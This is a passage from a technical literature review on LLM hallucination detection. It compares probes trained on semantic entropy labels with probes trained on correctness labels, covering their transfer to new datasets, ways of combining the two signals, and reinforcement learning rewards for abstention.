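They also checked whether the entropy probe responds to uncertainty or only to a question's topic. They gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy also fell, although it was trained on questions without passages. A probe that had learned only to recognise topics would not have reacted this way. The entropy probe could still have been reacting to the presence of a long passage, and adding irrelevant passages of the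 same length would test that.

### Results on familiar and unseen datasets

The two probes performed similarly on the datasets they were trained on. Their average AUROC difference across datasets ranged from 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probe to 2.8 points in favour of the entropy probe, depending on the model and answer length. On datasets the probes had not trained on, the entropy probe had the higher AUROC in every case. The table gives the size of that difference in AUROC points, its standard error over datasets, and the layers each probe used.

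| Model | Answers | Lead of entropy probe, unseen datasets | Layers, entropy probe | Layers, correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 | 28–32 | 12–16 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 | 21–25 | 25–29 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 | 76–80 | 75–79 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 | 28–32 | 18–22 |
| Llama-3-70B | Long | 6.2 ± 1.9 | 76–80 | 31–35 |
| Llama-2-70B | Long | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 74–78 | 76–80 |

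A lead of 7.7 points means about eight more correctly ranked pairs in every hundred.

The lead is large and consistent, but all six rows use the same four datasets, so they are not independent confirmations. For Llama-2-7B the gap was especially wide on BioASQ, whose many yes-no questions tend to have low entropy. A guess on a yes-no question is also right about half the time, probably more often than a guess on an obscure open question. An entropy probe could therefore do well on BioASQ just by detecting how many answers are plausible.

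The shifts are also fairly mild. The experiment covers new datasets and, with BioASQ, a new subject, but all four datasets consist mostly of short factual questions. It includes no questions with false premises and does not test whether either probe can tell an ambiguous question from one the model cannot answer.

Semantic entropy computed directly from ten samples ranked errors better than either probe. It requires no training, so it has learned nothing that could fail to carry over to a new dataset. The entropy probe uses less compute once trained, because it needs no extra samples.

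### Training sets and layers behind the comparison

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the probes were trained. The main text describes training a probe on one dataset and testing it on the others, but the caption to the layer-by-layer plots describes training on every dataset except the one used for testing. An appendix clarifies that each probe in the tables and bar charts was trained on a single dataset, but it doesn't clarify which method was used for the layer-by-layer plots.

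A probe trained on a single dataset is the most affected by that dataset's peculiarities, so the leads in the table may be larger than a user would see after training on a mixture of datasets. If the caption describes the plots accurately, the entropy probe kept its lead even when both probes were trained on three datasets.

The choice of layers also removes some of the control that makes probes attractive. For each type of probe, Kossen and colleagues found the five adjacent layers with the highest average AUROC on familiar data and joined their hidden states into one input. The two probes in each row therefore used different activations, and in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B they had no layer in common.

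Still, the choice of layers probably does not explain the entropy probe's lead. For Llama-2-70B with short answers, the probes shared four of their five layers, yet the entropy probe led by 7.9 points. It also led on unseen datasets across a range of layers in the layer-by-layer plots for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

The experiment does not rule out overfitting. A probe that reads five joined layers of Llama-2-7B has 20,480 weights to fit with 2,000 examples, and both probes used a standard software library's default penalty on large weights. The correctness probe could easily have picked up features that happen to predict errors in its training set, so a stronger penalty might have helped it more than it would have helped the entropy probe.

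### What might explain the difference

Kossen and colleagues offer two arguments discussed earlier as hypotheses. Entropy may be easier to read from hidden states than correctness is, or correctness probes may learn cues that work only on their training dataset.

The evidence for the model-internal hypothesis is that probes predicted entropy better than correctness on familiar data. But if correctness labels were harder to learn from, the correctness probe should also have been worse than the entropy probe at detecting errors on familiar data, and it was not. This suggests that the correctness probe relied on dataset cues. The result is not conclusive, because the correctness probe was trained on the same quantity it was tested on, and that advantage could have hidden the harm from noisy labels.

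Label noise may explain part of the entropy probe's lead over the correctness probe on Llama-2-70B. The lead was 7.9 points with short answers, graded by word overlap, but only 2.2 points with long answers, graded by GPT-4. Cleaner grading may have narrowed the gap. However, the long-answer experiment also used fewer training examples, and the researchers removed examples with middling entropy only from the entropy probe's training set.

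To separate the hypotheses, researchers could regrade the same short answers with a strong judge, or draw a fixed number of training questions from one, two or three datasets. They could also measure how well each probe predicts its own target on new data. If the model-internal hypothesis is right, the entropy probe should still predict entropy well there, while the correctness probe should get worse at predicting correctness.

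In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used pairs of factual and hallucinated answers to find the direction in the hidden states that leads from the average factual answer to the average hallucinated one. Removing that direction cut a probe's AUROC from 0.928 to 0.499, which is chance. The directions for different datasets were at right angles to each other, so a probe trained on one dataset's correctness labels would get no signal from another dataset's direction if it relied only on the first dataset's direction.

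This fits the dataset-cue hypothesis, but Lee and colleagues prefer the explanation that different types of hallucination leave different traces in the model. A correctness probe would then fail on a new dataset because the errors themselves differ. They did not check whether entropy directions align better across datasets, and they caution that their paired answers prevent a direct comparison with semantic entropy probes. They also found that a strong penalty on large weights raised AUROC to 0.952, which makes the untuned penalty in the earlier experiment more of a concern.

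### On familiar data, the better signal depends on the model

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, by Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), compares entropy and correctness signals in four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions come from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended questions adapted from multiple-choice exams. Each dataset contributed 1,000 questions, with 700 for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing. A language model graded the answers. Both probes read the hidden state just before the model began to answer.

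The AUROC scores below include semantic entropy computed from ten samples ("sampled entropy").

| Dataset | Score | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Sampled entropy | 0.884 | 0.844 | 0.752 | 0.823 |
| | Entropy probe | 0.723 | 0.779 | 0.748 | 0.729 |
| | Correctness probe | 0.813 | 0.888 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| BioASQ | Sampled entropy | 0.737 | 0.717 | 0.777 | 0.811 |
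| | Entropy probe | 0.697 | 0.622 | 0.776 | 0.798 |
| | Correctness probe | 0.669 | 0.709 | 0.746 | 0.759 |
| MedicalQA | Sampled entropy | 0.688 | 0.648 | 0.701 | 0.772 |
| | Entropy probe | 0.626 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.539 |
| | Correctness probe | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.755 | 0.569 |

The paper emphasises the contrast between Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA. Sampled entropy scores higher than the correctness probe on Llama (0.884 to 0.813), but the probe scores higher on Qwen (0.888 to 0.844). This comparison does not isolate the effect of the label source, because the entropy score also uses ten samples and the probe uses none.

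Comparing the two probes is fairer. The correctness probe has the higher AUROC in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, including all four on TriviaQA. The three exceptions are all on BioASQ, which was also the entropy probe's best dataset in the earlier transfer results for Llama-2-7B. With only 150 test questions, most of these AUROCs have a standard error of 0.03 to 0.06, so many of the individual gaps could be due to chance.

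Confident errors help to explain Qwen's results. On TriviaQA, many of its answers, including a substantial number of wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of zero, so sampled entropy could not rank them against each other. The correctness probe gave these answers a range of scores, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. The theoretical argument about confident errors predicts this extra signal in the hidden state.

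Phillips and colleagues show that correctness labels can add information on familiar questions. They never train on one dataset and test on another, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the entropy probe's lead on unfamiliar questions.

### Combining the two signals

Across the four models, the rank correlation between sampled entropy and the correctness probe on TriviaQA was only 0.34 to 0.54, so each signal might catch errors that the other misses. Phillips and colleagues therefore trained a second logistic regression to combine them:

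risk = σ(a × entropy + b × probe's estimate that the answer is wrong + c)

Suppose training gives the weights a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = −2.5, which are invented for this example. Two answers have zero entropy, but the correctness probe estimates their chances of error at 0.2 and 0.7. Their combined risks are 0.13 and 0.40, so the combined score separates two answers that entropy alone could not. A third answer with an entropy of 1.2 and a probe estimate of 0.2 has a combined risk of 0.48, so an uncertain answer can still rank as risky even if the probe estimates a low chance of error.

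The benefit is clearest when a user will tolerate few errors. For each target error rate between 5% and 30%, the researchers used the 150 threshold-setting questions to find the loosest threshold that met the target, then measured the error rate on the test questions. Ministral got about half of the BioASQ questions wrong. With entropy scores alone, it could not bring the error rate of its remaining answers below 15% without abstaining on nearly everything, because some of its lowest-entropy answers were wrong. Adding the correctness probe lowered this limit.

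AUROC alone would not have shown that gain. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the correctness probe to sampled entropy lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved the excess area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.132 to 0.114. The excess area measures how far the curve lies above that of a perfect ranking. An error among the most confident answers affects it heavily because the error raises selective risk at almost every level of coverage, whereas AUROC gives every pair of answers the same weight.

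The average gap between the target and actual error rates also fell for Ministral, from 0.071 to 0.061. But for Qwen on BioASQ it rose from 0.197 to 0.389, so adding correctness information does not guarantee that a system will stay within a strict error limit.

Combining the correctness probe with sampled entropy gave mixed results, although the paper describes the AUROC gains from combining signals as consistent. The combined score had a higher AUROC than sampled entropy alone in only five of the twelve model-dataset pairs, and a smaller excess area in seven. It reduced the excess area for Qwen and Gemma on all three datasets and for Llama on none. Adding the correctness probe to the entropy probe, which takes less compute than sampling, worked better, reducing the excess area in eleven of the twelve pairs.

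Part of the problem may be that Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same 700 questions as the correctness probe, whose predictions were bound to look better on those questions than on new ones. They acknowledge this and expect the effect to be mild, but it could explain some of the worst results. For Ministral on MedicalQA, sampled entropy scored 0.772 and the correctness probe only 0.569, yet the combination scored 0.628, perhaps because it gave the probe too much weight. Fitting the combination on questions the probe had not seen would be a simple fix.

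This could get worse on a new dataset. If the correctness probe loses accuracy there, as it did in the experiment by Kossen and colleagues, the combination will still give it the weight learned from familiar questions. A useful test would be to train both probes and the combination on TriviaQA, then apply them unchanged to BioASQ.

### Wrong answers that never vary

Some of the errors that entropy misses are completely stable. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, drew ten samples per SQuAD question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For about 12% of the model's wrong answers, all ten outputs were identical. The share with zero semantic entropy must be at least that large, since answers that differ only in wording also form a single group. (The figure of 36% from the fine-tuning experiments counts confident errors as a share of all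 items, so the two are not comparable.)

At a practical threshold, entropy misses more wrong answers than just these identical ones. Li, Dai and Li set the entropy threshold so that 80% of right answers fell below it. Before any fine-tuning, 30.3% of wrong answers on SQuAD and 33.7% on NQ also fell below it, so they would have passed as safe.

They then tried to make the errors less stable by fine-tuning the model on several phrasings of each reference answer, hoping that a model that varied its wording would also vary its facts when it did not know them. The share of missed errors fell to 22.4% on SQuAD and 19.0% on NQ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.778 to 0.807, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 69.3% to 60.8%. Training the model to prefer varied phrasings over repetitive ones raised AUROC to 0.816 without that loss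 of accuracy. Both methods need reference answers, so the improved uncertainty score, unlike the original, depends on outside labels.

How stable an error looks also depends on the sampling temperature. *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, reports confident errors in Mistral models at a temperature of 1 and more of them at 0.5. A fixed entropy threshold therefore means different things under different sampling settings, so a comparison between label sources should keep those settings the same.

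Semantic entropy is especially poor at separating right from wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, with heavy overlap between the two ranges, and its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. The experiment used only five samples at a temperature of 0.7, which probably lowered entropy, but the result is a clear case where outside labels supply information that the spread of the samples lacks.

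Errors in longer answers can also be harder to detect from semantic entropy when they follow other errors. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long responses from four Qwen3 models. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28% to 34% lower entropy than the one that began the run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The follow-on claims made up 79% of the 13,758 false claims in the comparison.

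One explanation is that the model builds on its earlier invention as if it were true, so its later claims have low semantic entropy. If so, a training set that labels each claim by semantic entropy would mark many of these later inventions as safe. The main probe comparisons could not reveal this problem because they used answers of at most one sentence.

### Broader benchmarks and newer models

No known study has repeated the comparison between entropy and correctness probes on unseen datasets using newer models. The original comparison used models from 2024 or earlier, and more recent evidence covers only parts of the question.

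*SeSE* (2025), which proposes another entropy-based score, supports the finding that predictors trained on correctness transfer poorly. Averaged over five language models, a logistic regression trained to predict correctness from embeddings (numerical representations of text) lost substantial accuracy on new datasets. The paper's own score, which needs no training, did better on both familiar and new data. This shows the benefit of having no training set to overfit, but not that a predictor trained on entropy labels would have the same advantage.

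In the same experiment, P(True) also performed worse when its example questions came from a different dataset. Kossen and colleagues had found that such a change usually did not affect it. Both versions put correctness labels in the prompt, and because the results conflict, it is unclear how much a few labelled examples make a score dependent on the dataset they came from.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is much broader. It tested 16 methods of detecting hallucinations on 17 datasets, which include question answering, summarisation, mathematics and code, with four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, a correctness probe called SAPLMA had an average AUROC of 0.810 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.809 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.625 and 0.590 for sampled semantic entropy.

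Sampled entropy does much worse here than in either of the main probe studies. One reason may be that the benchmark includes multiple-choice and reading-comprehension questions as well as TruthfulQA. Its version of semantic entropy also used five samples and, for both of these models, did slightly worse on question answering than a simple measure of word overlap between the samples. The gap therefore cannot be attributed to the label source alone.

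The benchmark also includes a method named SEP, after the semantic entropy probe, but according to an appendix, the researchers fitted it to labels marking answers as correct or hallucinated, so its results don't test entropy as a training target. They also split each dataset into training and test questions, so the main results measure performance on new questions from familiar datasets.

However, Li, Fang and colleagues store the sampled answers, hidden states and correctness labels that their methods share. Researchers could use these to refit one probe to predict entropy and another to predict correctness, then test each probe on the datasets it wasn't fitted on. This would extend the 2024 comparison to all four newer models without generating new answers.

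## Studies of transfer from correctness labels alone

Kossen and colleagues found that correctness probes transferred worse than entropy probes, but they trained each correctness probe on a single dataset of mostly short factual questions. Other researchers have trained predictors on correctness labels from broader or quite different data, then tested them on other datasets. Their studies show whether anything carries over and how much accuracy drops. None of them also trained a predictor on the model's own uncertainty, so they can't show that uncertainty labels would have done worse. Several include an untrained uncertainty score, but that comparison only tests whether training helps at all.

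Another possible explanation for the weak transfer of correctness probes is that the number and variety of training datasets matter more than the source of the label. The same studies help test this explanation.

### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to forecast whether it would get a question right, a forecast they call P(IK). They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share that were right as the question's label. They then added a small output layer to the model and fine-tuned the whole model on these labels.

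One version was trained only on TriviaQA, and another was also trained on arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a story-completion test. The table gives the AUROC and Brier score of each version. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on all four | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier, trained on all four | Brier, trained on TriviaQA only |
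|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.873 | 0.864 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Arithmetic | 0.987 | 0.928 | 0.042 | 0.194 |
| Python | 0.881 | 0.687 | 0.109 | 0.164 |
| LAMBADA | 0.853 | 0.606 | 0.108 | 0.431 |

The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems nearly as well as the version trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, its ranking was not far above chance, and its Brier score was much worse than that of a constant prediction of 0.5. It gave almost every LAMBADA passage a low P(IK), so a threshold carried over from TriviaQA would have made the model abstain on most of them. The problem was milder on arithmetic, but even there its Brier score was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. Ranking on the new tasks improved with model size.

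P(IK) also responded sensibly when the input included a relevant article, although the model had trained only on bare questions. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained newer models to turn the same kind of prediction into a decision. Before working on a problem, the model chooses to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. To label each problem, the researchers sampled five attempts at it. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right. A multiple-choice science question needed at least three right attempts, because guessing succeeds more often on multiple-choice questions.

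They score the decisions by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate". The table compares two training methods. One fine-tuned the model on explanations that a stronger model wrote for each label. The other used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model when its decision matched the label.

| Model | Method | Mathematics test, trained on mathematics | Mathematics test, trained on science | Science test, trained on science | Science test, trained on mathematics |
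|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The untrained models scored 0.51 to 0.53 on mathematics and 0.42 to 0.46 on science. Training on science therefore helped the models on mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did. Transfer from mathematics to science was much weaker for the 4B model, which scored 0.51 on science, about the same as random decisions would.

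The mathematics test may be easier to do well on. It combines school problems with competition problems of very different difficulty, so a model can score well by recognising which kind it has. To check this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source. The real decisions beat the shuffled ones by 3.4 to 9.6 points across six models. But the real scores were between 0.75 and 0.89, so the shuffled decisions must still have scored about 0.65 or more. The models learned something about individual problems, but a good part of the mathematics score comes from recognising the source.

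A harder test used 722 Python problems. The untrained models attempted all of them, which gave macro F1 scores of 0.36 and 0.41. After training on mathematics or science alone, the scores rose to between 0.57 and 0.64. Delegating at random at the same rates would have raised the scores to about 0.45, so choosing which problems to delegate accounted for between 0.11 and 0.18 of the gain.

Training on correctness labels can also damage the problem-solving ability that the labels are supposed to measure. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on bare "solve" and "delegate" labels for mathematics, the model kept only 10.5% of its original performance on the problems. Reinforcement learning left performance almost unchanged.

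### Judging an answer the model has written

A predictor given both the question and the answer has more information than one given only the question. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow each answer with a stated confidence, such as "61%". The training questions were addition, subtraction and similar arithmetic. The target confidence was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so an easy question could get a low target if most questions of its type were hard.

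The researchers tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The second group was much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy was 65%, compared with 21% in training. The scores below are mean squared errors, calculated like the Brier score but multiplied by 100.

| Confidence score | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
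|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained on accuracy by question type | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability of "True", trained on each answer's correctness | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| One constant value, chosen on the training set | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Trained confidence was clearly best on questions with several right answers, but on multiplication and division the untrained score was best and stated confidence did no better than a constant. Elsewhere the paper gives different errors for the fine-tuned model, 29.0 and 12.7, which narrow both gaps but don't change which score is best.

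The untrained score is at an obvious disadvantage on the first test. There are 46 primes below 208, so a model that spread its probability evenly over them would give each one about 2%, even though every answer would be right. The result is therefore better evidence of where answer probabilities fail than of how well correctness labels transfer. The two trained scores also differ by 11.7 points on this test, although both came from correctness labels. Lin and colleagues think the "True" probability probably overfitted.

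In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of shifts. They collected about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, graded the answers of six Llama 2 and Mistral models, and trained each model to predict whether its answers were correct. In one version, they trained a small network on the model's frozen activations. In the strongest version, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the activations.

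The main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was not among the 16 training datasets. The researchers also made an open-ended version by removing the answer options. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the untrained scores. More examples helped further, but the gains were smaller after about 5,000.

Among the untrained scores, agreement among ten sampled answers could be well calibrated but was very poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking the model to state its confidence separated them about as well as the weaker trained versions did, but was poorly calibrated. The weak result for sampling is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Kossen and colleagues, in which semantic entropy from ten samples ranked errors better than either probe. The two studies used different questions and computed different scores from the samples, and either difference could explain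 the conflict.

Kapoor and colleagues then looked at four kinds of shift:

- **Subject.** The training data contained almost no social science, but the adapters did about as well on it as on other subjects.
- **Format.** Adapters trained on multiple-choice questions worked well on open-ended ones. The network on frozen activations did not transfer effectively in that direction.
- **Solvability.** On questions with no known answer, the adapters gave lower confidence than the untrained model did.
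- **Code.** The training data contained no programming, and the results on 62 easy programming problems were mixed.

The table gives the details for code. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 41.0% | 46.4% |
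| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 70.2% | 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 | 0.702 | 52.7% | 56.1% |

Ranking improved for all three models, while calibration got worse for two of them. Llama 2 solved only two of the 62 problems, so its AUROC depends on where those two correct answers ranked. Its calibration error implies an average confidence of at least 43%, although nearly all its programs failed. An abstention threshold set on the training data would have accepted many of the failed programs.

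Long answers add a difficulty because they can mix right and wrong details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and mark each name, date or citation in a response as supported or not. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations at each token. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* groups this method with the factuality probes of Han and colleagues (2025), which are also trained on correctness labels.

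The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, the annotation system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The researchers trained the probes on TriviaQA and on their extended version of LongFact, a set of requests for detailed factual answers. They also tested the probes on HealthBench (medical prompts) and MATH (mathematics problems). The table compares the AUROC of a linear probe with that of the best of three untrained scores (perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy).

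| Test set | Used in training | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, best untrained | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, best untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Yes | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| HealthBench | No | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| MATH | No | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The probes performed at least as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, while the untrained scores got worse. This is the best transfer result for correctness labels in these studies. However, the shift is fairly mild, since the questions in both datasets call for long factual answers. The training and test labels also both came from automated annotation, so a probe that had learned the annotator's biases would score higher on HealthBench for reproducing them.

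MATH is a bigger change, because the probe has to evaluate a whole solution instead of a name or date. Semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on MATH for the 8B model. Adding adapters raised the trained scores to between 0.875 and 0.983 on the four test sets, above every untrained score for both models.

These scores are still too low for reliable abstention. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the best probes caught only about 70% of the invented ones in long answers. Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to stop a model mid-answer and make it abstain. They report that reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

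### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

A predictor trained on one model's correctness labels might learn which questions are hard for language models in general. That knowledge could carry over well to new questions, but it would have little to do with the model's own state.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, reflects that model's own abilities. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on the TriviaQA questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. P(IK) therefore partly reflected each model's own abilities, but a gap of about six percentage points is small for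 questions on which one model succeeded and the other failed.

Later work on judging written answers points even more towards general knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B could learn to judge Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B could itself. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when it judged text from a different model. Their detector for Mistral Small did about as well when trained on Llama's responses as when trained on Mistral's own. So a correctness label for a written answer may stay useful after the model changes, even though it doesn't describe what the new model would say.

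Kapoor and colleagues also measured how well a predictor does using the question alone. They kept the correctness labels but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones, so the predictor could learn only which kinds of question the model tended to get wrong. It did about as well as the network on frozen activations but significantly worse than the full adapter method. This result gives some support to the dataset-cue argument, particularly for simple probes. Training that changes the activations seems to depend less on such cues.

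The results differ for the 2026 models when they decide before answering. Yang and colleagues compared their Qwen models' decisions on the 722 Python problems with each model's own success rate and with that of OLMoE, a model from another family. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the decisions still correlated with the model's own at 0.22 to 0.32. When they instead controlled for the model's own success rate, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09. OLMoE was the only comparison model, and another Qwen model's success rate might have been harder to distinguish from the model's own.

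These findings are compatible if the two tasks require different information. A second model can use its own knowledge to check a written answer, so a stronger model may be the better judge. Predicting whether a model will succeed before it has tried requires information about that particular model.

### The effect of training-set variety

The best evidence on the variety of training tasks comes from Kadavath and colleagues' test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, because neither version of their classifier had trained on it. The version trained only on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.624, and the version trained on four tasks had 0.752. Both versions were trained on the same kind of label.

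That gain of 12.8 points is larger than the 2.2 to 10.5 points by which entropy probes beat correctness probes on unseen datasets in Kossen and colleagues' experiment. The models and questions differ too much for a close comparison, but variety can evidently matter as much as the label source did in that experiment.

The gain may not have come from variety itself. One of the three added tasks was arithmetic, which GSM8K problems require, so the added data may have helped because it was relevant. The broader version may also have been trained on more examples. Kapoor and colleagues provide some evidence that the number of examples doesn't explain the gain, because 1,000 examples from their varied collection were almost as useful as 20,000.

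Training on more varied tasks did not fix calibration. On GSM8K, the classifier trained on TriviaQA was mostly underconfident, while the one trained on four tasks was overconfident. If a model used these classifiers to decide when to abstain, it would withhold too many answers with the first and too few with the second.

Obeso and colleagues compared kinds of training data more directly, using linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. On long answers, probes trained only on TriviaQA had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia questions they were trained on. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the trivia-trained probes on TriviaQA. The comparison isn't entirely even, since one long answer contains many labelled entities and a trivia answer contains only one.

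The mathematics and science results are harder to explain by the variety of the training data. The mathematics data covered three benchmarks with a wide range of difficulty, yet training on it prepared Qwen3-4B poorly for science. Mixing sources within one subject may add little if the new subject requires different knowledge.

A single dataset of short questions therefore looks like one of the least favourable settings for correctness labels. Entropy probes might also improve with more varied training data, and so could keep their lead. The layer-by-layer plots from Kossen and colleagues may show this, but their training data was much less varied than the 16 datasets of Kapoor and colleagues or a mixture of trivia, arithmetic, stories and code.

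## Reinforcement learning and self-training

In the experiments described so far, researchers fixed the labels before training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The rule can use correctness labels, the model's own uncertainty or both. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which questions call for "I don't know", because the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions determine when the model should abstain.

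### The break-even calculation

Suppose a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, the average reward is above zero only when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. An answer with a 60% chance averages 0.2, and one with a 40% chance averages −0.2.

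If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ instead of 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p > λ/(1 + λ). Setting λ = t/(1 − t) puts this break-even point at a chosen confidence t. Changing the reward for abstaining also moves the break-even point.

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| +1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| +1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
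| +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. As the reward rose, coverage fell from 85% to 76% to 66%, and selective risk fell from 32% to 26% to 24%. The researchers concluded that a reward of 0 works best, but they measured success as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also gives abstention a value of 0. If each abstention counts as half a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2. The best reward depends on how much an error harms the user compared with an abstention.

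### How a group of samples teaches abstention

The calculation assumes that the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that supplies this information indirectly. GRPO samples several replies to each question, compares each reply's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average replies more likely.

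Suppose a model samples four replies to a question under the +1, 0, −1 rule. If one is right, two are wrong and one abstains, the average reward is −0.25. The abstention's reward of 0 is above that average, so abstaining becomes more likely. If two are right, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where more of its sampled answers are wrong than right. What it learns depends on both the correctness labels and the spread of its own answers.

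This creates a problem when the model is confidently wrong. If all four replies give the same wrong answer, they all get −1, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. Correctness labels should have their clearest advantage on such errors, yet this kind of training can miss them unless the model sometimes abstains on those questions by chance. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the researcher supplies the "I don't know". Terven and colleagues also point out that when every reply in a group is an answer, changing the confidence threshold in their reward shifts all the rewards equally and so doesn't affect what the model learns.

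Training can also fail in the opposite direction, by making a model abstain too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Every such group makes abstaining more likely. In one setting, Llama 3.1 8B ended up abstaining on every question. All its replies then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

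### Correctness rewards on new datasets

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on three other datasets, two of which, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, require the model to combine several facts. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents. R-Tuning is a supervised baseline that trains the model to say "I don't know" on questions where none of 256 sampled answers is right.

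| Test set | Prompting only: right / wrong | R-Tuning: right / wrong | Three-way reward: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 43.9 / 49.2 | 25.9 / 42.5 | 43.8 / 30.9 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 / 53.9 | 23.2 / 26.7 | 33.2 / 18.9 |
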